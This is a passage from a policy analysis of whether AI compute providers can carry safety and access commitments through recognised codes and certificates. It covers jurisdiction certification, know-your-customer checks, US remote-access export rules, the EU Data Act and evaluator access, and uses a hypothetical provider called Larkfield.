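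These studies cover developers, and none measured whether a compute provider kept a promise about customers' training runs. They do suggest that a signature alone is weak evidence that a company will keep its commitment. Companies were more likely to take steps that outsiders could easily see, such as publishing a framework, so a commitment to report training runs should leave records that someone will inspect.

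### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that a new international organisation certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. It would first examine whether a jurisdiction's laws and regulators met minimum standards for overseeing AI. National regulators would still license and inspect companies. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those jurisdictions.

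Aviation already has a system like this, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether another country's aviation authority meets international standards. If the authority doesn't, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. India lost its top rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015. Until then, Air India couldn't open new routes to the United States, regardless of how well it maintained its own planes.

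Under the proposal, other countries would accept Larkfield's Osaka site as long as Japan held a certificate and Larkfield obeyed Japanese rules. Foreign assessors would not need to enter the building, so the proposal suits high-security sites better than a company certificate does. It also discourages developers from moving to uncertified countries, because they would lose access to markets and chips.

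The proposal has two serious difficulties. First, the import ban would be hard to apply, because customs officers can't see whether AI from an uncertified country helped to design a car or wrote a line of its software. The second difficulty is political. The scheme needs the countries with the most computing power to join, and they would have to accept that outsiders could judge their regulators inadequate. States have accepted such judgements on aviation and money laundering, but only after agreeing on what a competent regulator does, and they have hardly begun to do that for AI.

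### Extending accreditation to AI safety

A less ambitious option is to extend the networks that already recognise assessors across borders. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, observes that companies don't know which firms to hire to check their compliance with the many new AI rules. Its plan for standards bodies makes certification and assurance the "unifying layer" between different systems. Desai also recommends accreditation, where appropriate, to verify that assessors are competent and impartial.

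Larkfield would benefit if the accreditation bodies added weight security to their existing arrangement. A Japanese buyer would then have reason to trust an accredited German assessor's certificate for Columbus, without anyone first negotiating a treaty.

But someone has to write the standard first. A scheme owner could assemble one for weight security at SL2 largely from existing controls. For dangerous capabilities in a model, however, accreditation bodies would be certifying competence in a method that experts still dispute. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave while auditors understand controls and evidence, and that neither skill qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. The tests for a frontier model could also change several times between peer evaluations of an accreditation body.

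### Can recognised codes carry these commitments?

The case that compute providers can carry safety commitments through recognised codes and certificates has five premises:

1. Most very large training runs take place on the machines of companies that could sign.
2. A signatory can keep its commitment and prove that it did.
3. Assessors in different countries would judge the same facts alike.
4. Providers gain from signing and lose something if they break the promise.
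5. Other governments accept the result.

The premises are strongest for weight security up to about SL3. Reporting large runs could follow once countries agree on a counting rule. The third premise currently fails for the other two commitments, and a code would need backing from a law that defines a valid assessment or a lawful finding.

One objection to the first premise is that Google and Meta train on their own machines. They meet the definition of a compute provider, so they could sign. The commitments on weight security and reporting would still work fairly well, because an outside auditor can inspect Google's data centre as easily as Larkfield's. But the commitments to require a safety assessment and to suspend service would lose most of their force, because the company would have to enforce them against itself. For these companies, an authority with power over the developer has to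 do what an independent host might otherwise do.

Customer confidentiality bears on the second premise. The developer at Columbus doesn't want Larkfield to learn about its methods. The first two commitments require little information that Larkfield doesn't already have, and an auditor can work under a duty of secrecy. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and cloud companies have to report images of child abuse. A safety assessment would require much more access to the model, but the developer could give the assessor that access without involving Larkfield.

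Critics of the third premise can point out that AI safety standards are unsettled and that an early certificate might lock in a bad one. This is a good reason to leave model safety out of a first code, but a weaker reason to wait on security, where the lower levels rest on long experience. Some testing of AI behaviour is also entering ordinary audits. Desai reports that the AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certification of AI agents, which includes new tests every quarter. CSET suggests that the EU's code may shape expectations elsewhere, in which case assessors in several countries would at least start from the same text.

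The fourth premise is the weakest for a purely voluntary scheme. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to compare four options for AI developers. It rates industry-led certification medium to low on both security and likely compliance, because companies have little reason to join and the organisers may weaken the rules to attract them. Government-enforced standards rate highest on both but impose the highest costs. Approval for federal use, which could be an extension of FedRAMP, falls in between.

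These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern developers, but the same logic applies to hosts. Larkfield is more likely to accept a demanding certificate if doing so gives it access to government contracts or if its largest customer insists. Mitch and colleagues also think companies may follow rules more sincerely when they helped write them.

Relocation weakens the fourth premise further. If Larkfield's commitments make training more expensive or slower, the developer can train in a country whose providers have made no such commitments. But a frontier run needs chips and power that only some countries can supply, and chip exporters can narrow the choice further. Rules that apply where a model is sold are harder to escape than rules that apply where it is trained. A developer that leaves Ohio for a more lenient country must still give the EU its safety framework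 if it wants European customers. Security is the commitment least likely to drive developers away, since they want their weights protected anyway.

Governments may reject the fifth premise outright when national security is involved. A ministry that believes a model could help design weapons won't rely on a foreign firm's word that nobody can steal it, and may suspect the firm reports to its home government. Close allies might still accept some results if they sent joint assessment teams or let each side repeat a few tests, such as checking the limit on how fast data can leave the building. A German team could confirm that limit at Columbus in an afternoon without learning how the American staff obtained their clearances.

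## Access commitments: who may use large-scale compute

Providers and governments use "access" for three different promises about computing power. Larkfield might promise to refuse certain customers, to serve everyone else on fair terms, or to let evaluators and authorities examine what runs on its machines.

A provider can keep one of these promises and break the other two. Larkfield could check every customer's ownership and turn away every company it has promised to refuse. It could still rent all of Columbus to the AI developer, despite promising universities 5% of the chips, and make a visiting auditor wait until next year. The promises can also conflict, since a customer that Larkfield has to refuse could complain that it was denied fair terms. A promise of fair terms therefore needs an exception for lawful refusals.

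### Know-your-customer checks

A provider can refuse a customer reliably only if it knows who the customer is. A know-your-customer check verifies a customer's identity and ownership before or while the provider serves it. Banks already make such checks, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require them of compute providers. The scheme would cover only customers whose total computation reached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. It would work in four steps:

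1. The provider tracks each large customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
2. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects details of its registration, directors and owners, and checks them against government registers.
3. The provider compares the customer with high-risk profiles set by the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, owners in a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need.
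4. The provider reports any match and keeps records. If a customer crosses the threshold without a completed check, it loses access.

An AI developer could try to evade the checks by splitting its work among providers. Some bank customers do something similar, making several smaller cash transactions because American banks must report those above $10,000. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their customer lists, if competition law allows it, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists have in common.

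A customer could also hide behind a shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would make this harder, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Larkfield would have to obtain ownership documents itself.

Egan and Heim want a legal duty with penalties, and the history of banking supports them. American regulators did not enforce the reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Compute providers would probably comply no better with a voluntary code without penalties than banks did with an unenforced law.

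### From proposals to a rule in force

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American infrastructure providers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses, identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. The checks would have applied however little computing a customer used, so a student in Lyon renting one small server would have gone through them. Larkfield's Osaka subsidiary, a company formed under Japanese law, would apparently have had duties only if it resold its American parent's service.

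The department never finished the rule after President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind it.

Congress took up a different approach, based on export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

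The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the Senate's version covers only infrastructure as a service, while the House text seems to reach finished software as well. Under the Senate version, BIS could stop Larkfield from renting bare machines to a Chinese company but not from letting the same company train a model on Larkfield's managed platform. IAPS wants platforms included. It also warns that the House wording could let BIS restrict access to American AI models, and recommends that Congress set careful limits if it grants that power.

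The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A day earlier, in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman named three chip bills under discussion for the annual defence bill, but not this one. If Congress doesn't pass this bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

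Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A code could complement such a law by having signatories promise to use the reporting channel.

Without waiting for Congress, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing capacity to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

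The threshold is low. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts it to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the peak rate and utilisation assumed for Columbus, they would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Egan and Heim wanted to count a customer's total computation, so that checks would fall on the few developers of the largest models. The BIS rule counts capacity instead, so it covers companies that will never train such a model.

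The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre that starts serving such customers after delivery needs authorisation at that point, and sites that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of an online shop, are exempt.

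Chip sellers have to find out how the operator of a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the operator won't or can't say, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. Larkfield's chip supplier will therefore ask who rents the machines in Osaka. A certificate for Larkfield's customer checks might help, but the supplier must still be able to give BIS the underlying information.

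The rule may go beyond BIS's powers. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Providers should still expect BIS to enforce the rule while the question of its powers remains open.

### Approving a foreign data centre in advance

A government can also approve a foreign site in advance instead of examining each shipment. Under the United States' long-standing validated end-user programme, an approved foreign company can receive certain goods without an individual licence for each delivery. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres.

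An applicant had to describe its customers and its physical and computer security, and agree to visits by American officials. The reviewing agencies also considered the host country's own export controls. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, revised the approvals and added baseline security duties due to start a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The duties drew on FedRAMP's High requirements, so an American security standard would have become a condition for receiving chips abroad.

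An approval of this kind resembles a certificate, because it concerns a named site, depends on stated conditions and allows for repeat inspections. But the government that grants it can withdraw it when policy changes. In August 2025 BIS announced that it was revoking the ordinary validated end-user status of chip factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK hynix. It called the status a loophole and did not accuse the factories of breaking their conditions. A provider that builds a data centre relying on such an approval takes the same risk.

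BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it along with the data-centre approval. The general validated end-user programme remains, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Advance approval may also survive in another form for chips sent to the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that these chips now need a licence unless everyone in the transaction has prior approval, though other law firms' summaries do not mention this.

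### An American refusal at a Japanese site

Suppose a robotics company in Osaka asks Larkfield for 1,000 H100 chips at the Osaka site. The company is Japanese, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. Japan does not object to the customer, while the American rule requires a licence because 1,000 chips exceed the threshold.

The American rule applies in Osaka without any recognition by Japan, because Larkfield's chips remain subject to American export law wherever they are. If Larkfield bought chips that fell outside American law, the rule would not apply to them. The rule also does not apply in Columbus, Ohio, because it covers only data centres outside the United States. Unless another law forbids it, the robotics company could therefore rent the capacity in Columbus that Larkfield must refuse it in Osaka.

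If an international code required signatories to refuse any customer that any member country has listed, Japan would have to enforce American foreign policy against a company it regards as harmless, and the United States would have to enforce Japan's list. Governments that disagree about a customer are unlikely to accept this, however good the other's assessors are. They could more easily recognise refusals based on the United Nations' sanctions lists, which they all have to apply already.

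Countries can still recognise the check behind the refusal. Competent Japanese and American assessors should agree on whether the robotics company has a parent company in Shenzhen, because that is a question of fact. Banking already works roughly like this. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards for customer checks, while countries keep their own sanctions lists. A bank may rely on a check by another institution, including a foreign one, but remains responsible if the check was wrong.

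For this to work, the assessor should report the details, not just whether the customer passed. A Chinese investor's 20% stake in the company would fall below the 25% threshold in the 2024 proposal, but an American exporter would still want to know about it. The Japanese assessor could report the ownership percentages and voting rights, and each country could apply its own rule to them. The owners' names are personal data, so Larkfield would also need a legal ground for sending them to the United States.

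A worse conflict arises if one country forbids what another requires. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran soon after American sanctions on the bank took effect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if the evidence suggests a company ended a contract to comply with those sanctions, the company has to prove that it had a different reason. The Blocking Statute doesn't cover chip controls. If a government passed a similar law that did, Larkfield could not obey both that law and the chip controls, and signing a code would not help it.

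### The arguments over exclusion

The case for refusing customers is that renting a chip gives a company nearly the same computing power as owning it, so chip controls that cover only sales are easy to get around. IAPS cites reports that China might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. Some of that capacity could help train models for military use.

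One reply is that renting out compute is less dangerous than selling chips. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers partly because a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and shut it off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after its sale. They preferred to require licences only for entities on an official list. The provider's control is a good argument for watching customers closely, but shutting them off is less useful after a training run has finished, because they may already have downloaded the weights.

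Opponents of exclusion also argue that it drives customers to other suppliers. The former congressman writes in Townhall that Congress put satellites under strict export rules in 1998, and that foreign manufacturers then sold satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

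The satellite case shows that this can happen, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence about rentals because they concern chips sold inside China, where sales controls and Chinese government policies also affect demand. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Osaka probably does so because the alternatives at home are scarce or worse, so refusing to rent to it would hurt the company in the short run. Over ten years, the refusal might strengthen Huawei. The two sides disagree largely about which period matters more.

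Exclusion by headquarters is also unfair to companies with no military connection. The rule's defenders can answer that it leaves small users alone and that BIS considers licence applications case by case. But the rule gives sellers and data centres a reason to refuse more customers than it requires. Larkfield risks a penalty if it wrongly serves a customer, but loses only a sale if it refuses a harmless one. Banks have responded to similar pressure by dropping whole groups of customers. A code could help by requiring signatories to explain refusals, allow appeals and publish the number of refusals each year.

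### What happened to the SWIPO codes

The EU has already tried to get fair terms from cloud providers through voluntary codes. A customer that wants to leave a provider has to move its data, often pay a transfer fee, and rebuild its software on the new system. In 2018, an EU regulation on non-personal data required the European Commission to encourage companies to write their own codes on switching, with a deadline of November 2019. An industry group, SWIPO (Switching Cloud Providers and Porting Data), produced one code for infrastructure and another for finished software.

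The codes mainly required disclosure. Before customers signed a contract, a signatory had to tell them how they could leave, what formats their data would be in, how long the move would take and what it would cost, but it could still charge for the move.

In February 2022 the Commission proposed binding rules instead, and the EU adopted them in 2023 as the Data Act. The Act's preamble gives the limited uptake of the codes as one reason. Its switching duties have applied since 12 September 2025:

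- A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice.
- The provider must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible.
- Switching fees may not exceed the provider's costs, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge them at all.
- An infrastructure provider must take reasonable measures to help the customer get comparable results from the same type of service elsewhere.

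The SWIPO codes had little time to succeed, since the Commission proposed the law only about two years after they appeared. But more time would probably not have solved the problem that a provider loses money when it helps a customer leave. The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, by contrast, helps providers show that they meet a duty they already have under the GDPR. Providers had no comparable legal duty to do what the SWIPO codes required, so they could avoid the obligations by refusing to sign, and they lost little by doing so.

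In January 2024, the month the Data Act entered into force, Google dropped its fees for customers leaving its cloud. Amazon and Microsoft followed in March. Britain's competition authority was investigating the cloud market at the time, so the Act may not have been the only cause. Still, the three companies dropped the fees under legal pressure, when the codes had not led them to do so. They also dropped them for customers outside the EU, who had no right to this under the Act.

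A voluntary promise to keep capacity for universities has the same weakness. If Larkfield reserved 5% of its 25,000 chips at Columbus and gave the time away, it would lose about $22 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. It might do this for a while to please its government, but it would be more tempted to stop whenever the AI developer offered more. The promise would be stronger as a term of a public contract or subsidy, because Larkfield would then lose money by breaking it.

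The Data Act's rights help a customer leave a provider, but they don't oblige another provider to offer that customer a suitable cluster at a reasonable price.

### Who gets publicly funded computing time

Governments that want universities and small companies to have computing power can pay for it themselves. The EU's AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, with support staff for AI developers. Companies can apply for three sizes of allocation: a trial of up to 5,000 hours on a single GPU, a faster route for up to 50,000 hours, and a large-scale route above that, with proposals reviewed by experts.

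Start-ups and small companies can get free compute time for innovation projects. Applicants must be established in the EU or another eligible country, work mainly on civilian projects, and explain what they need it for. A programme can enforce these conditions easily because it can end an allocation or reject the next application.

The allocations are small compared with a frontier training run. Larkfield's cluster at Columbus would use 50,000 GPU-hours in two hours. A company can adapt an existing model with that much compute, but it can't train one that competes with the largest models.

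Other governments involve private providers. Under India's national AI programme, approved companies offer GPUs at agreed rates, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States serves American researchers and educators, partly with donated capacity, including $20 million in cloud credits pledged by Microsoft. The Indian arrangement is more dependable because providers are paid for each hour and the government can remove them from the approved list if they fail to deliver, whereas a donor can give less the next year.

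None of these programmes recognises another's decisions about who deserves computing time, and they have little reason to, because each spends its own taxpayers' money. They could still share technical reviews. If European experts found that a project's software ran efficiently on 500 chips, an Indian programme would not need to repeat that test before making its own decision.

### What a host can promise evaluators

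The third kind of access is for people who want to examine a model or a training run. Larkfield can grant only part of this access. It controls the building, the machines and its own records, so it could promise to admit accredited auditors, preserve its logs, and give evaluators a separate cluster for their tests. It could also promise not to close an evaluator's account just because a test of a model's hacking ability looks like an attack.

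Normally, only the developer can give permission to examine the model. The developer decides whether evaluators get the weights or just a chat window, whether they can test a version without its safety training, and whether they may read the training data or speak to the researchers. If Larkfield copied the weights for an evaluator without the developer's permission, it would break its contract and its promise to protect the weights from theft. The access commitment in a code for hosts should therefore cover "facilities and records", and a developer's commitment should cover the model.

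The developer could authorise access in advance through its contract with Larkfield. If a named evaluator arrived during a run, the contract could require Larkfield to load the latest saved version of the model on a protected machine and let the evaluator run agreed tests. The developer could not then delay the visit until the run was over. It would probably insist on choosing the evaluators, so a monitoring body would need to check that the list was not limited to a firm friendly to the developer.

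A court can order Larkfield to hand over what it holds, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model from its developer. But these powers belong to particular governments, so a promise to admit "competent authorities" would leave it unclear whether American officials could inspect the Osaka site, where they have no power to enter without consent. The code would have to name the authorities for each site and specify whether they may share what they find. If the developer uses confidential computing and keeps the keys, Larkfield can't show officials the model even if it lets them into the machine hall.
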